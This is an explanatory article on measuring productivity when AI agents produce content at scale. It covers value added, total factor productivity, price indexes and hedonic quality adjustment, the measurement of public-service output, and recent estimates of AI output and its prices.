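# Measuring productivity when AI agents produce content at scale

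## What productivity is, and when counting output measures it

Productivity is how much a person, firm or country produces relative to what it uses to produce it. Economists follow it closely because, over decades, growth in output per hour of work lets people consume more without working more. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction, have made productivity harder to measure. They can write far more software, reports and advertising copy than human workers could, so a firm that adopts them usually sees a steep rise in the number of things it produces. Whether its productivity has risen nearly as much depends on what those things are worth.

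### The basic quantities

*Office of Productivity and Technology*, a handbook chapter from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), gives the official American definition of productivity. Productivity is the quantity of goods and services a producer makes (its output) compared with the quantity of inputs used to make them: labor, equipment, energy, materials and bought-in services.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American gross domestic product (GDP), uses a kayak maker to explain its industry accounts. The firm buys fiberglass, rubber, aluminum and energy, and employs someone to deliver the boats. To use invented numbers, suppose it sells 500 kayaks a year at $800 each and spends $150,000 on materials and energy. These purchases are intermediate goods because the firm uses them up in making another product. Subtracting their cost from sales of $400,000 leaves $250,000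 of value added, which is what the firm's own labor and capital contributed and is available for wages, taxes and profit.

Statisticians subtract intermediate goods to avoid counting the same thing twice. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $4, total sales are $7, but the bread is worth only $4. The value added at each stage ($1, $1 and $2) sums to $4. Value added summed over all industries equals GDP.

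Labor productivity is real output per hour worked. If the kayak firm's staff worked 5,000 hours, they produced $50 of value added per hour. Nominal output is measured at current prices, and real output removes the effect of price changes. If the firm raises its price to $880 and still sells 500 identical boats, its nominal sales grow 10% but its real output doesn't change. Statisticians usually calculate real output by dividing sales by a price index.

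Output per hour can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Economists therefore also compute total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. BLS still uses the framework that the economist Robert Solow set out in 1957:

TFP growth ≈ output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)

Output here is real value added, and each share is the part of value added that goes to that input. If output grows 5%, hours 2% and capital 3%, and 60% of value added goes to labor, TFP grows by 5 − (0.6 × 2) − (0.4 × 3) = 2.6%. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it includes the effects of new technology, better management and economies of scale, as well as any errors in measuring the other terms.

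None of these measures include consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have paid for a product minus what they did pay. Someone who would have paid $1,100 for the $800 kayak gets a surplus of $300.

### When a count is enough

Economists sometimes measure output by counting units. For an industry that makes "a single uniform product", the output index is this year's number of units divided by the number in a base year, according to BLS's *Industry Productivity Measures*, a 2017 account of its methods. At the time, BLS used physical quantities for some industries in mining, utilities and transportation, and for community hospitals, commercial banks and the postal service. Where an industry makes several products, BLS weights the growth of each by its share of sales, so a surge in a cheap product moves the total very little. A firm's own tally of documents or lines of code has no such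 weights. *Measuring Productivity* (2001), a manual for statisticians published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says that raw counts such as cars per day are useful for comparing one factory with another but hard to combine across different products.

The reason counts work in these cases is a matter of arithmetic. What a producer sells is worth the number of items times the average worth of an item, and so

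growth factor of value = growth factor of the count × growth factor of average worth per item

A count tracks value as long as the last term stays close to 1. For that, the units must be interchangeable, buyers must be willing to pay about the same price for each, and making more units must not change their value.

Steel and wheat roughly meet the conditions for measuring productivity by counting output. Both trade by grade, so tons of the same grade are interchangeable and sell for about the same price. A single farm can also double its harvest without moving the world price. The stable price is the least reliable of these conditions, because when every farm has a bumper year, the price falls and tonnage overstates the growth in the crop's value.

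Counting output is a much worse measure of productivity for text, code and images than for steel. *Defining Productivity*, a lesson on measuring programmers' work, points out that a ten-line repair may be worth more or less than a thousand-line feature. It also retells a story from Apple in the early 1980s, when the company tracked lines of code per day. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the QuickDraw graphics library, replaced 2,000 lines with a shorter and faster algorithm and reported his output as −2,000. His improvement counted as negative output, which can hardly happen with steel.

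For some products it is unclear what to count. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) ask what the unit of a song would be, perhaps its duration or its complexity, and whether an AI-generated song should have the same value as one by Taylor Swift. The value of one more item also falls much sooner for such products than for flour. A second ton of flour is as useful to a baker as the first, but a second report on the same market mostly repeats the first to a client who has already read it, and a second copy of the same file is worth nothing to them.

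### One hundred reports, then one thousand

A small hypothetical research firm sells 100 reports a year at $1,000 each. The next year it pays $15,000 for AI agents, cuts its price to $120 and sells 1,000 reports. For simplicity, we assume that its staff work 2,000 hours in both years and that it buys no other inputs in either.

| | Before | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports sold | 100 | 1,000 | +900% |
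| Price per report | $1,000 | $120 | −88% |
| Revenue | $100,000 | $120,000 | +20% |
| Payment for AI | $0 | $15,000 | |
| Value added | $100,000 | $105,000 | +5% |
| Value added per hour | $50.00 | $52.50 | +5% |

Of these figures, revenue per hour is a poor measure of productivity growth, because part of the revenue pays for work that the AI provider did. The OECD manual describes the same effect in ordinary outsourcing. When a firm buys in work that its staff used to do, sales per hour rise whether or not anyone has become more efficient. Value added per hour is less sensitive to the switch. The choice of measure can make a large difference. For Finnish makers of machinery and equipment between 1990 and 1998, the OECD calculated annual TFP growth of 2.7% when it set sales against all inputs, and 7.8% when it set value added against labor and capital alone. Both figures are correct, but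 they measure different things.

Labor productivity is a real measure, so even value added per hour, which looks like the best candidate and is up 5%, still has to be adjusted for price changes. That requires judging how useful a new $120 report is compared with an old $1,000 one, and the firm's accounts would be the same whatever the answer. If the two are equally useful, the price of a report has fallen by 88% and real output has risen tenfold, so the naive count is right. If a new report is 12% as useful as an old one, the price of a given amount of research has not changed, and real output is up 20%, or 5% after the AI bill. If it is less than 10% as useful, the thousand new reports add up to less research than the original hundred.

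The assumption about hours matters too. If the agents let the firm manage with 1,000 hours instead of 2,000, value added per hour rises 110% to $105, with the same reports and sales.

### Agents, tokens and the cost of one more item

The agents in this example are language models with supporting software. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that do software engineering (SE). Earlier coding assistants mostly completed a line or wrote an isolated snippet. An agent can look through a whole codebase, run commands, observe the results and decide what to do next, repeating this until it finishes or someone stops it.

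Language models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of billed tokens: those the agent reads, those it writes, those it rereads from a temporary store at a discount, and those it newly saves to that store. The cost of a task is the number of tokens of each kind times that kind's price, added up. Tokens are therefore an input, like electricity, and a firm that reports how many it has consumed is reporting an expense.

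Using more tokens does not reliably produce better work. Xu and colleagues had language models play employees who supervised an agent as it repaired software. With supervisors who kept asking for more work, the agent used about 21,100 tokens per task and solved 48.8% of the tasks. With supervisors who wanted a correct result at the least cost, it used 9,400 and solved 48.2%. The extra tokens did help on the hardest tasks, where the agent solved 39.8% with the first group of supervisors and 25% with the second. Because the employees were simulated and following instructions, the experiment is only indirect evidence about real offices.

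Agents differ from word processors and spreadsheets in how little one more item costs. In the research firm's first year, a report took 20 hours. At, say, $40 an hour, that is $800, and the firm would not have started a report that it expected to sell for less. A hundred reports therefore implied at least $80,000 in expected sales. Earlier office tools lowered the minimum for each report somewhat, but agents nearly remove it. With the staff's hours fixed, one more report adds only $15 to the AI bill, so any report that sells for more than that is worth producing. A thousand reports now imply only $15,000 in expected sales, so the minimum an outsider could infer from the count has fallen by about four-fifths even though the count has risen tenfold.

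Counting items can overstate what agents contribute, but the statisticians' usual fallback, adding up production costs, can understate it. When a firm makes a lasting asset for its own use, such as software, there may be no sale to observe, so national accounts often value the asset at what it cost to produce. Coyle and Poquiz argue that this method fails for content that costs almost nothing to generate. A useful program that an agent wrote for a few dollars would be recorded as worth only a few dollars.

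Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners, one of whom worked at an organization where AI-written code had grown from roughly four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase in the annual rate. The interviewee did not know what the increase was worth, in money or otherwise, though "clearly the AI tool is doing something", and advised treating a jump in code volume as a reason to look more closely, not as a basis for managing anyone's performance.

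### Three gaps between volume and value

The research firm's accounts don't show how far its report count differs from its quality-adjusted output. A thousand reports may contain ten times as much research as before, or less than before, and only evidence about the reports themselves can show which.

Another gap is between intermediate and final output. BEA's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines GDP as the value of final goods and services. A research report is rarely a final good. A bank might buy one to help it decide on a loan, which makes the report an intermediate good, like the fiberglass a kayak maker buys. The $120,000 that clients pay is revenue for the research firm and an intermediate cost for the clients, and the two cancel when statisticians add up the economy. Total output grows only if the clients then sell more or better products. The same holds inside a single company,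 where code that never reaches a user is an unused intermediate good. AI services are also intermediate goods when firms buy them, and Coyle and Poquiz note that existing surveys tend to lump these purchases together with other software, which makes it hard to trace where they end up.

Finally, private gain can be larger or smaller than social value. The research firm is $5,000 better off, but if its new reports are as good as the old ones, its customers have gained far more. They save $880 on each of the hundred sales that would have happened anyway, which adds $88,000 of consumer surplus that the firm's value added doesn't include. Coyle and Poquiz also expect cases in which measured output falls while people become better off, for example when a chatbot sorts patients accurately and fewer of them need a paid consultation.

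But the firm's gain may also come at someone else's expense. Some of its 900 extra sales may have come from a competitor. And if the reports contain errors, the clients who act on them bear the loss, so one bad report that costs a client $10,000 outweighs the firm's whole improvement. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the AI transition around this problem, and objects to economic models in which cheap machine output turns directly into realized value. In its model, the cost of producing measurable work falls toward zero while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time, so firms profit from releasing unchecked work while the risk spreads to everyone else. This theoretical result does not establish how large the harm is in practice, but it explains how agents could make a firm more profitable while the economy around it gains little, or even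 loses.

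## How price indexes adjust output for quality

The research firm's revenue rose from $100,000 to $120,000, but its accounts don't show how much research that money bought. Statisticians have the same problem in most industries, because firms report sales in dollars and seldom in physical units. They estimate real output by deflation, which means dividing spending by an index of what the same goods cost from one period to the next. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), buyers spend $14 on a product whose price index is 112, against 100 in the base year. Real output is 14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50 in base-year prices. Any error in the index causes an error in real output, and therefore in productivity. If the index overstates inflation by one percentage point, measured output growth is about one point too low.

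### Combining prices

With a single product, the index is just the ratio of two prices. With several, each price needs a weight. BEA illustrates the choice with a fruit market:

| | Quantity, year 1 | Price, year 1 | Quantity, year 2 | Price, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | $0.20 | 20 | $0.25 |
| Oranges | 30 | $0.10 | 20 | $0.20 |

Spending rises from $5 to $9. Economists have three standard formulas for the part of that rise that is due to prices. Here p is a price, q a quantity, the small numbers are years, and Σ means adding up over all goods:

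Laspeyres price index = Σp₂q₁ ÷ Σp₁q₁ = $8.50 ÷ $5.00 = 1.70

Paasche price index = Σp₂q₂ ÷ Σp₁q₂ = $9.00 ÷ $6.00 = 1.50

Fisher price index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche) = √(1.70 × 1.50) ≈ 1.60

The Laspeyres index compares the cost of year 1's basket in the two years, and the Paasche index does the same for year 2's basket. The two indexes differ because shoppers moved away from oranges, whose price doubled. Dividing the $9 by each index gives real growth of 6% with the Laspeyres index, 20% with the Paasche and 13% with the Fisher. Shoppers bought 40 pieces of fruit in both years, so a count of pieces would show no growth. Real output grew because they switched to apples, which cost more per piece.

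BEA uses the Fisher formula for each pair of neighboring years and multiplies the yearly changes together. Before 1996 it used the prices of one fixed year, which overstated growth after that year. Products that become cheap tend to sell in much larger quantities, and valuing those quantities at the old, high prices gave them too much weight. Using old prices would also overstate growth for a product that AI agents have just made cheap. At last year's price of $1,000 each, the firm's thousand reports would count as $1 million of output.

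### When the product itself changes

The formulas assume that an apple in year 2 is the same product as an apple in year 1. To keep that true, BLS follows particular items in particular shops for its consumer price index (CPI). The matched-model method compares prices only when the identical item is on sale in both periods. It is simple and needs no judgment about quality, but it leaves out price changes that occur when one version replaces another. For many products, most price changes happen then, according to BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI*. If a maker sells a phone at $600 all year and then replaces it with a better one at $600, the matched-model index doesn't move, although buyers now get more for their money.

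When an item disappears, BLS picks a similar one to replace it. Williams (2020) separates two cases in *Quality Adjustment in the CPI*. If the replacement is comparable, BLS counts the whole price difference as a price change. If it isn't, BLS can impute the price change, for instance by assuming that the item's price moved in line with those of similar goods. It then counts the rest of the gap between the old and new prices as a difference in quality.

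When a replacement product differs only in size, a price index can adjust for the difference by dividing price by quantity. *At What Price?* (National Academies, 2002) reports that when a 14.5-ounce can of tomato sauce replaced a 16-ounce one, BLS treated the entire difference in price per ounce as a price change. If the price per can stayed the same, the price per ounce rose by about 10%.

Overlap pricing requires the old and new versions of a product to be sold at the same time. If a shop offers the old phone at $500 and the new one at $600 in the same week, the statistician counts the new phone as 1.2 old ones, on the assumption that buyers who can choose either would not pay $100 more unless they thought the new one was worth it. The method works badly if the shop is clearing old stock at a discount, or if buyers don't yet know how good the new version is.

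Hedonic regression can work without an overlap. It treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimates what the market charges for each, using many versions on sale at the same time:

ln P = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + ε

P is the price, ln P is its natural logarithm, each X is a characteristic, and ε is the part of ln P that the characteristics don't explain. If the other characteristics stay the same, one more unit of a characteristic adds its coefficient β to ln P, which multiplies the price by e^β. For small coefficients, β is close to the proportional change in price, so a coefficient of 0.15 means a price roughly 15% higher.

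In a simplified BLS example, long sleeves on a shirt have a coefficient of 0.15, and pure cotton, as opposed to a blend, has a coefficient of 0.25. Suppose a long-sleeved cotton shirt at $30 replaces a short-sleeved blend at $20. The model predicts that the new shirt would have cost 20 × e^(0.15 + 0.25), or $29.84, in the earlier period. The index therefore records an increase of 16 cents instead of $10.

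The adjustment can also reverse the sign of a price change. In another of BLS's examples, a 42-inch high-definition plasma television at $1,250 replaces a 27-inch picture-tube set at $250. The model gives an estimated earlier price of $1,345 for the plasma set, so a fivefold rise in the sticker price becomes a 7.1% fall after adjustment.

### The thousand reports again

The same steps apply to the research firm's new reports. Suppose that for one month the firm sold both kinds, the old at $1,000 and the new at an introductory $300. Overlap pricing then treats a new report as worth 0.3 of an old one. Later the price of a new report falls to $120. It now takes 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.33, new reports to match one old report, so the quality-adjusted price is $400 and the price index is 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4. Real output is $120,000 ÷ 0.4, or $300,000 in first-year prices, so it has tripled while the number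 of reports has risen tenfold.

Other treatments of the same sales give very different answers:

| How the statistician treats a new report | Worth in old reports | Price index | Growth factor of real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable with an old one | 1.00 | 0.12 | 10 |
| Overlap pricing at $300 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Imputation from rivals whose prices did not change | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.2 |

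The result in the middle row depends on one month's prices. If the firm had introduced the new report at $200, real output would only have doubled.

A hedonic regression would need a list of characteristics, and they are hard to choose. Page count might have predicted the price of reports well when people wrote them, because long reports usually took more research. An agent can add pages for almost nothing, so a regression with the old coefficient would count padding as quality. Coyle and Poquiz note that statisticians mostly apply matched models and hedonics to goods such as cars, whose characteristics are visible and fairly stable, while improvements in AI services are intangible and come quickly. They suggest customer ratings, usage data and performance benchmarks as substitutes. None of these is a price, so someone would still have to decide how much money a better rating is worth.

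A cost-based adjustment, one of the methods BLS lists, would understate improvements in an agent's output, since they may cost very little to make.

### Light, computers and mobile phones

Economists have long suspected that ordinary price indexes miss much of the gain from new products. The best-known case is Yale economist William Nordhaus's history of artificial light. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* recounts how he experimented with wood fires, oil lamps and light meters because he wanted the price of light, whatever device produced it. The unit is the lumen-hour. A candle gives off 13 lumens, so it must burn for about 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours.

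HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* summarizes Nordhaus's estimates of how long people had to work for the same amount of light in different periods. In the Stone Age it took 58 hours, mostly spent gathering wood. By 1800 it took about five hours, and by 1992 less than a second. Lamps became much more efficient over this time, going from about 0.06 lumens per watt for a sesame-oil lamp to 2.6 for an electric bulb of 1883 and 68 for a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992.

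An index that compares candles with candles and bulbs with bulbs misses the gain people made when they switched from one to the other. Nordhaus calculated that conventional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of roughly a thousand. The quality of light is unusually easy to measure, because people want one thing from it and a meter can measure that, but nobody has a comparable unit for research reports.

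Computers brought quality adjustment into the American national accounts. Until 1985, BEA assumed that computer prices never changed. It then adopted a hedonic index developed with IBM. Ellen Dulberger, an IBM economist, found that hedonic indexes for computer processors fell by nearly a fifth a year between 1972 and 1984, about twice as fast as a matched-model index. Makers were slow to cut the prices of old machines when better ones appeared, so the matched-model index, which compares each machine only with itself, missed much of the decline.

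Consumer prices show a similar fall, with the CPI for computers and related goods dropping by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. A computer with the characteristics of a 2005 model became that much cheaper, but most people bought a better one, so the drop doesn't mean that a typical buyer spent three-quarters less. By this measure, a household that spent the same amount in both years would have bought four times as much computer in 2018.

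In 1996, the Boskin Commission, a panel of economists appointed by the Senate Finance Committee, estimated that the CPI as a whole overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year. It attributed 0.6 points of that to new products and better quality, and most of the rest to shoppers switching between goods and stores. An error of 0.6 points a year compounds to about 13% over two decades. BLS agreed that high-technology goods were hard to measure, but considered the evidence too fragmentary to say how large the bias was. To explain slow productivity growth, such errors would have to have grown over time.

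New kinds of products are harder still, because they have no earlier version to compare with. Mobile phone service went on sale in the United States in 1983, but BLS did not include it in the CPI until 1998, after its price had fallen a long way. In *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI*, Jerry Hausman estimated that this omission had made the CPI for telecommunications rise more than two percentage points a year too fast. He used data on how demand responds to price to infer the price at which nobody would buy the service. He then treated the arrival of mobile phones as a fall from that price to the actual one, which counts the consumer surplus from the new product. The method's weakness is that nobody has seen sales at prices as high as the starting price, so the size of the gain depends on the assumed shape of the demand curve.

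### Objections to hedonic adjustment

The CPI is meant to measure the price of a given product, not household spending. Critics of hedonics suspect that it understates inflation, because a household replacing a broken television has to pay $1,250 even if a regression estimates that the same set would have cost $1,345 a few months earlier. But quality adjustments don't always lower measured inflation. BLS has used hedonic models for televisions since January 1999 and found their effect small and mixed in direction. A 2021 paper compared BLS's published television index with a strict matched-model index and found that the matched-model index fell faster, by 1.38% a year. The 2019 list of adjusted items in BLS's *Quality Adjustment in the CPI* also includes rent, clothing, appliances and smartphones. Buildings deteriorate with age, so an unchanged rent buys a slightly worse home, and correcting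 for this raises measured inflation.

Hedonic models can still over-adjust. If high-definition sets are also better built, and the model has no variable for build quality, its coefficient for high definition includes the value of better construction. Coefficients also go out of date. A model estimated when plasma screens were a luxury will overvalue them once they are ordinary. BLS re-estimates its models about every two years, which limits the error from outdated coefficients but not the error from missing variables.

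A deeper objection is that improving a product's characteristics does not necessarily make it more useful. A processor that is twice as fast does little for someone who only writes letters. Conversable Economist makes this point about AI tools, whose extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to some level and much less beyond it. The same objection applies to token price indexes. The usual reply is that hedonic coefficients come from the prices people pay, so a feature that no buyer wants should earn no premium.

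This reply is convincing only when buyers can choose a version without the feature. Once every computer on sale is fast, the letter writer has to buy speed along with everything else, and prices no longer show what speed is worth to him or her. But leaving quality out is no more neutral, because a statistician who doesn't adjust the research firm's prices assumes that a new report is as good as an old one, which is the most generous assumption in the table.

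### Services without a price

Services are harder to adjust than goods because they often differ from one customer to the next. The hardest are those that people receive free, such as state schooling or, in Britain, most hospital treatment, because without a price there is no sales revenue for statisticians to deflate.

In a competitive market, a price reflects both what a product costs to make and what buyers expect to gain from it (UK Statistics Authority, *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity*, 2025). When there is no price, statisticians can use the costs or try to measure the benefits. National accounts traditionally used costs and set output equal to inputs. *How to Measure Government Productivity* (ab Iorwerth, 2006) notes that this fixed measured productivity growth in government at zero. If a hospital used AI to treat 10% more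 patients with the same staff and equipment, its measured output would not change. If it treated the same number with fewer staff, its measured output would fall. According to Stephen Aldridge, a British government economist, most countries still measure public output by its inputs.

Britain began to measure the output of some public services directly in the late 1990s, and its statistical office then asked the economist Tony Atkinson to review the methods. His final report, *The Atkinson review* (2005), set out principles that the UK Statistics Authority still endorses. Under these principles, statisticians should treat public output as much like market output as possible and adjust it for quality, but only by the service's own contribution to the outcome. A school, for example, should get credit only for its own effect on exam results, which also depend on parents. Statisticians should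 also allow for public services becoming more valuable as the economy grows richer, check productivity figures against independent evidence, and publish margins of error.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts activities such as operations and consultations and weights each by its cost. Suppose a hospital performs 10 operations at £5,000 each and 1,000 consultations at £50 each, so that each activity accounts for half its costs. If consultations rise by 10%, the raw count rises by almost 10%, but weighted output rises by 5%. The ONS then multiplies the result by a quality factor. For hospital procedures, the factor draws on survival after surgery, estimated health gains, waiting times and patient surveys.

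A quality factor can outweigh the count. The UK Statistics Authority compares a factory that makes one good brick with the same factory making two broken ones. The number of bricks has doubled, but output has fallen by 100% because nobody would pay for them. Published figures for 2023 include a milder case. Public order and safety, which covers courts, prisons, probation and fire services, did more that year but did it worse, according to the Office for National Statistics:

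| UK public services, 2023 | Growth in weighted activity | Growth in quality-adjusted output |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Public order and safety | 2.9% | −4.7% |
| All public services | 2.1% | 2.5% |

Courts handled more cases and rising prisoner numbers put pressure on prisons, but court delays lengthened and reoffending increased. Inputs also grew by 4.9%, so measured productivity fell by 9.1%. In education, better exam results had the opposite effect, doubling the growth shown by the activity count.

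Atkinson's proposals changed the statistics slowly. *Progress in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations* (2009) estimated that better measurement added 5.1 percentage points to measured growth in government output between 1995 and 2005. In 2023, ONS measured 61.9% of public service output directly. It still set output equal to inputs for the rest, including defence and immigration. British GDP still excludes the quality adjustments. European accounting rules forbid them because countries have no common method and their contributions to the EU budget depend on the accounts. The UK Statistics Authority expects GDP to include them when Britain adopts the 2025 version of the international standard.

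The estimates are also imprecise. The Office for National Statistics' *Public service productivity, quarterly, UK* (August 2026) estimated that productivity grew 0.9% in 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3% to 3.2%. A change of one or two percent from AI would be hard to detect in a single year.

Weighting by cost also undervalues cheap services that do a lot of good. The UK Statistics Authority gives the example of a program that helps people stop smoking, which costs far less than the cancer operations it prevents. If the program works, fewer operations are needed and measured output may fall. An AI service that costs pennies per patient would likewise get almost no weight, however much it helped.

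ONS, itself a public service, has a simple measure of its own productivity, the number of statistical bulletins and articles it publishes per full-time employee. The UK Statistics Authority acknowledges that this ignores quality and suggests adjusting for major statistical errors, but it did not make this work a high priority.

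## Putting a price on what AI models produce, paid for or free

AI models are hard to price because better versions keep arriving, as with computers, and because most people use them without paying, as with state schooling. The U.S. national accounts have no line item for AI, according to the BEA paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. The spending is spread across cloud computing, software, professional services and other categories. BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) add that most research concerns the use of AI, and that little is known about its production.

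### From electricity to dollars

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated how much AI models in the United States produce, starting from the electricity they use. Each type of AI chip draws a known amount of power at full load. If a chip and its share of the cooling draw one kilowatt, for example, a data center that uses a million kilowatt-hours has run its chips for a total of a million hours. Korinek and McKelvey used projections of electricity use and data on which chips the data centers contain to estimate the hours for each type of chip, then multiplied those hours by the chip's hourly rental price. They used the lowest contract price available for each type and held it constant over time.

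This method puts spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The amount of computing grew faster than spending, roughly tripling each year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from chip sales. It covers the whole world and shows faster growth in spending (291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025), but they judge the two estimates consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage.

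AI companies use computing power to train new models and to run finished ones for users (inference). They publish very little about how they divide it, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed an even split.

### The price of an answer

A price index for AI needs a definition of "the same product", since the models on sale change every few months. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They grouped the models into tiers by score on benchmarks, standard tests of ability. Korinek and McKelvey took the lowest price per million tokens in each tier, calculated a Fisher index for each pair of neighboring months and chained the results. A new top tier enters the index a month after it appears, so the index only compares prices for levels of performance that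 were already on sale.

This index falls by 97% a year, which means that a dollar buys about 35 times as many tokens as it did a year earlier. But models have also been writing longer answers to benchmark questions, by a factor of about 2.2 a year, so the number of answers a dollar buys grows more slowly:

growth factor of answers per dollar = 35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 16

The cost of an answer therefore fell by 94% in a year, to about a sixteenth of what it had been. Spending grew by a factor of 2.45 in 2024, so real inference output grew by a factor of about 39 (2.45 × 16). The adjustment for length treats extra words as a cost, so a model that writes twice as much without scoring any better has not produced more by this measure.

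For training, Korinek and McKelvey used an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Together with the tripling of computing power, this makes training output grow about ninefold a year. They assumed that computing was split evenly between inference and training, and averaged the two growth rates to get their headline figure for 2024, growth of 2,290%, or a factor of 24. If inference used only a quarter of the computing, the factor would be about 16. Their average values both activities at the old year's prices, whereas a Fisher index of the same two figures would give a factor of about 18.

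The definition of the product matters much more than either of these choices:

| What counts as the same product | Yearly change in its price | Growth factor of inference output, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A token, whichever model wrote it | about 0% | 2.45 |
| A unit of computing | −21% | 3.1 |
| An answer at a given benchmark score | −94% | 39 |
| A token at a given benchmark score | −97% | 86 |

The top row uses a finding by Demirer and colleagues that the average price developers pay per token has stayed roughly constant. Tokens from a model as good as the best of 2023 became about a thousand times cheaper, but buyers kept moving to better and more expensive models. Counting every token equally leaves out that improvement. The benchmark rows are based on the assumption that the price difference between tiers reflects how much buyers value a higher score.

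Some of Demirer and colleagues' findings cast doubt on that assumption. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, yet they account for less than 30% of the tokens sold. If most buyers choose a model that costs ten times as much as one with a similar score, the benchmark probably doesn't measure something they care about. An index that follows the cheapest model in each tier will therefore often follow one that most buyers didn't choose. Many buyers also don't need the most capable models. Programmers use models near the frontier, but people use much weaker ones for translation and role-play.

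The index could also understate progress. A new tier enters only after it has a previous month's price, so the index leaves out the gain from being able to do something no earlier model could. Hausman found the same kind of omission with mobile phones.

The data have narrower problems too. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for inference, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). However, Demirer and colleagues confirmed many of their own findings with data from Microsoft's cloud service. Korinek and McKelvey divide spending estimated from computing costs by an index of selling prices, which works only if AI companies' profit margins stay about the same. If a company cuts its prices by accepting a smaller margin, the index falls and measured output rises, even though the company's chips produce no more than before.

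### A $31 trillion AI sector

To get a figure comparable with GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI computing takes place on an island. The island imports electricity and labor, sells AI services to the human economy and invests in new models. Its "AI GDP" is what it sells and invests minus what it imports. For 2025, in billions of dollars:

109.6 (training) + 164.4 (AI services) − 11.9 (electricity) − 11.3 (labor) ≈ 250.7

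Several of these terms are rough estimates. Korinek and McKelvey set revenue from AI services at 1.5 times the cost of computing, and most of the labor bill at a tenth of that cost. The total, about $251 billion, is similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines.

AI GDP grew by about 145% a year in current dollars in 2024 and 2025, and by about 2,600% a year in real terms, which is a factor of 744 over the two years. It was $42 billion in 2023, so that real growth would bring it to $31 trillion in 2025 at 2023 prices, about the size of the U.S. economy.

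The $31 trillion is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices. Nobody would have bought it at those prices, just as nobody would have paid the research firm $1 million for a thousand reports. In 2025 prices, the same growth is from about $340 million in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, although buyers actually spent far more than $340 million in 2023. When relative prices change this quickly, a growth rate can be meaningful even though the level in another year's prices is not. Dividing the $31 trillion by GDP therefore doesn't give AI's share of US output.

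Even the growth rate measures capacity more than value. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that benchmark gains may not turn into economic gains, since people use powerful models for simple tasks or for tasks where the models help only a little. Lower prices also do little to raise revenue if demand responds only weakly to price. Demirer and colleagues estimated a short-run price elasticity just above one, so a 10% price cut raises tokens sold by slightly more than 10% and leaves spending almost unchanged. Their estimate comes from providers competing to sell the same model, so it may be of little use for predicting how demand grows over several years.

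### How much of this could GDP be missing?

Most AI output is an intermediate good, like the research firm's reports, so it adds to GDP only through what its buyers produce. If a hotel chain uses a model to answer booking requests and the cost of each answer falls to a sixteenth, the chain saves money but provides its guests with the same rooms as before.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound by assuming that all the quality improvement in AI passes directly into final goods. Real GDP growth would then have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The paper does not show the calculation, but ordinary index arithmetic gives similar figures. Revenue from AI services in 2023 was $28 billion by the paper's estimates, or about 0.1% of GDP. Raising that output 39-fold adds nearly 4% to GDP at 2023 prices but only about 0.2% at 2024 prices, because the services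 became much cheaper. A Fisher index falls roughly halfway between, at 2%. The same steps for 2025 give between 4% and 5%.

Almost all of the bound therefore comes from valuing new output at old prices. The bound also requires final goods to improve as fast as benchmark scores, which is implausible for hotel rooms. Korinek and McKelvey are concerned with the future and do not claim that the error in today's GDP is large. Chips and the internet mostly helped people work, so the number of workers limited the gains, but AI might replace labor outright. Buyers would then compare the price of an AI service with a human wage instead of with last year's model, and prices might stop falling so fast. Growth in AI capacity would show up in revenue, perhaps abruptly. Korinek and McKelvey want statisticians to prepare for this. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the AI developer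 Anthropic.

### Free chatbots and GDP-B

Estimates of output based on computing power include free use, which sales figures leave out. In 2025, according to Coyle and Poquiz, OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so roughly 4% of users paid for that plan. They list three ways to value free use: what the service costs to provide, what the paid version costs, and how much people in experiments say it is worth to them.

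GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) estimates consumer surplus, which GDP leaves out. It uses experiments in which people say how much money they would accept to give up a product for a while. Someone giving up a paid subscription takes the saved fee into account, so the answer measures the benefit beyond the price. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) explored the method for free digital goods.

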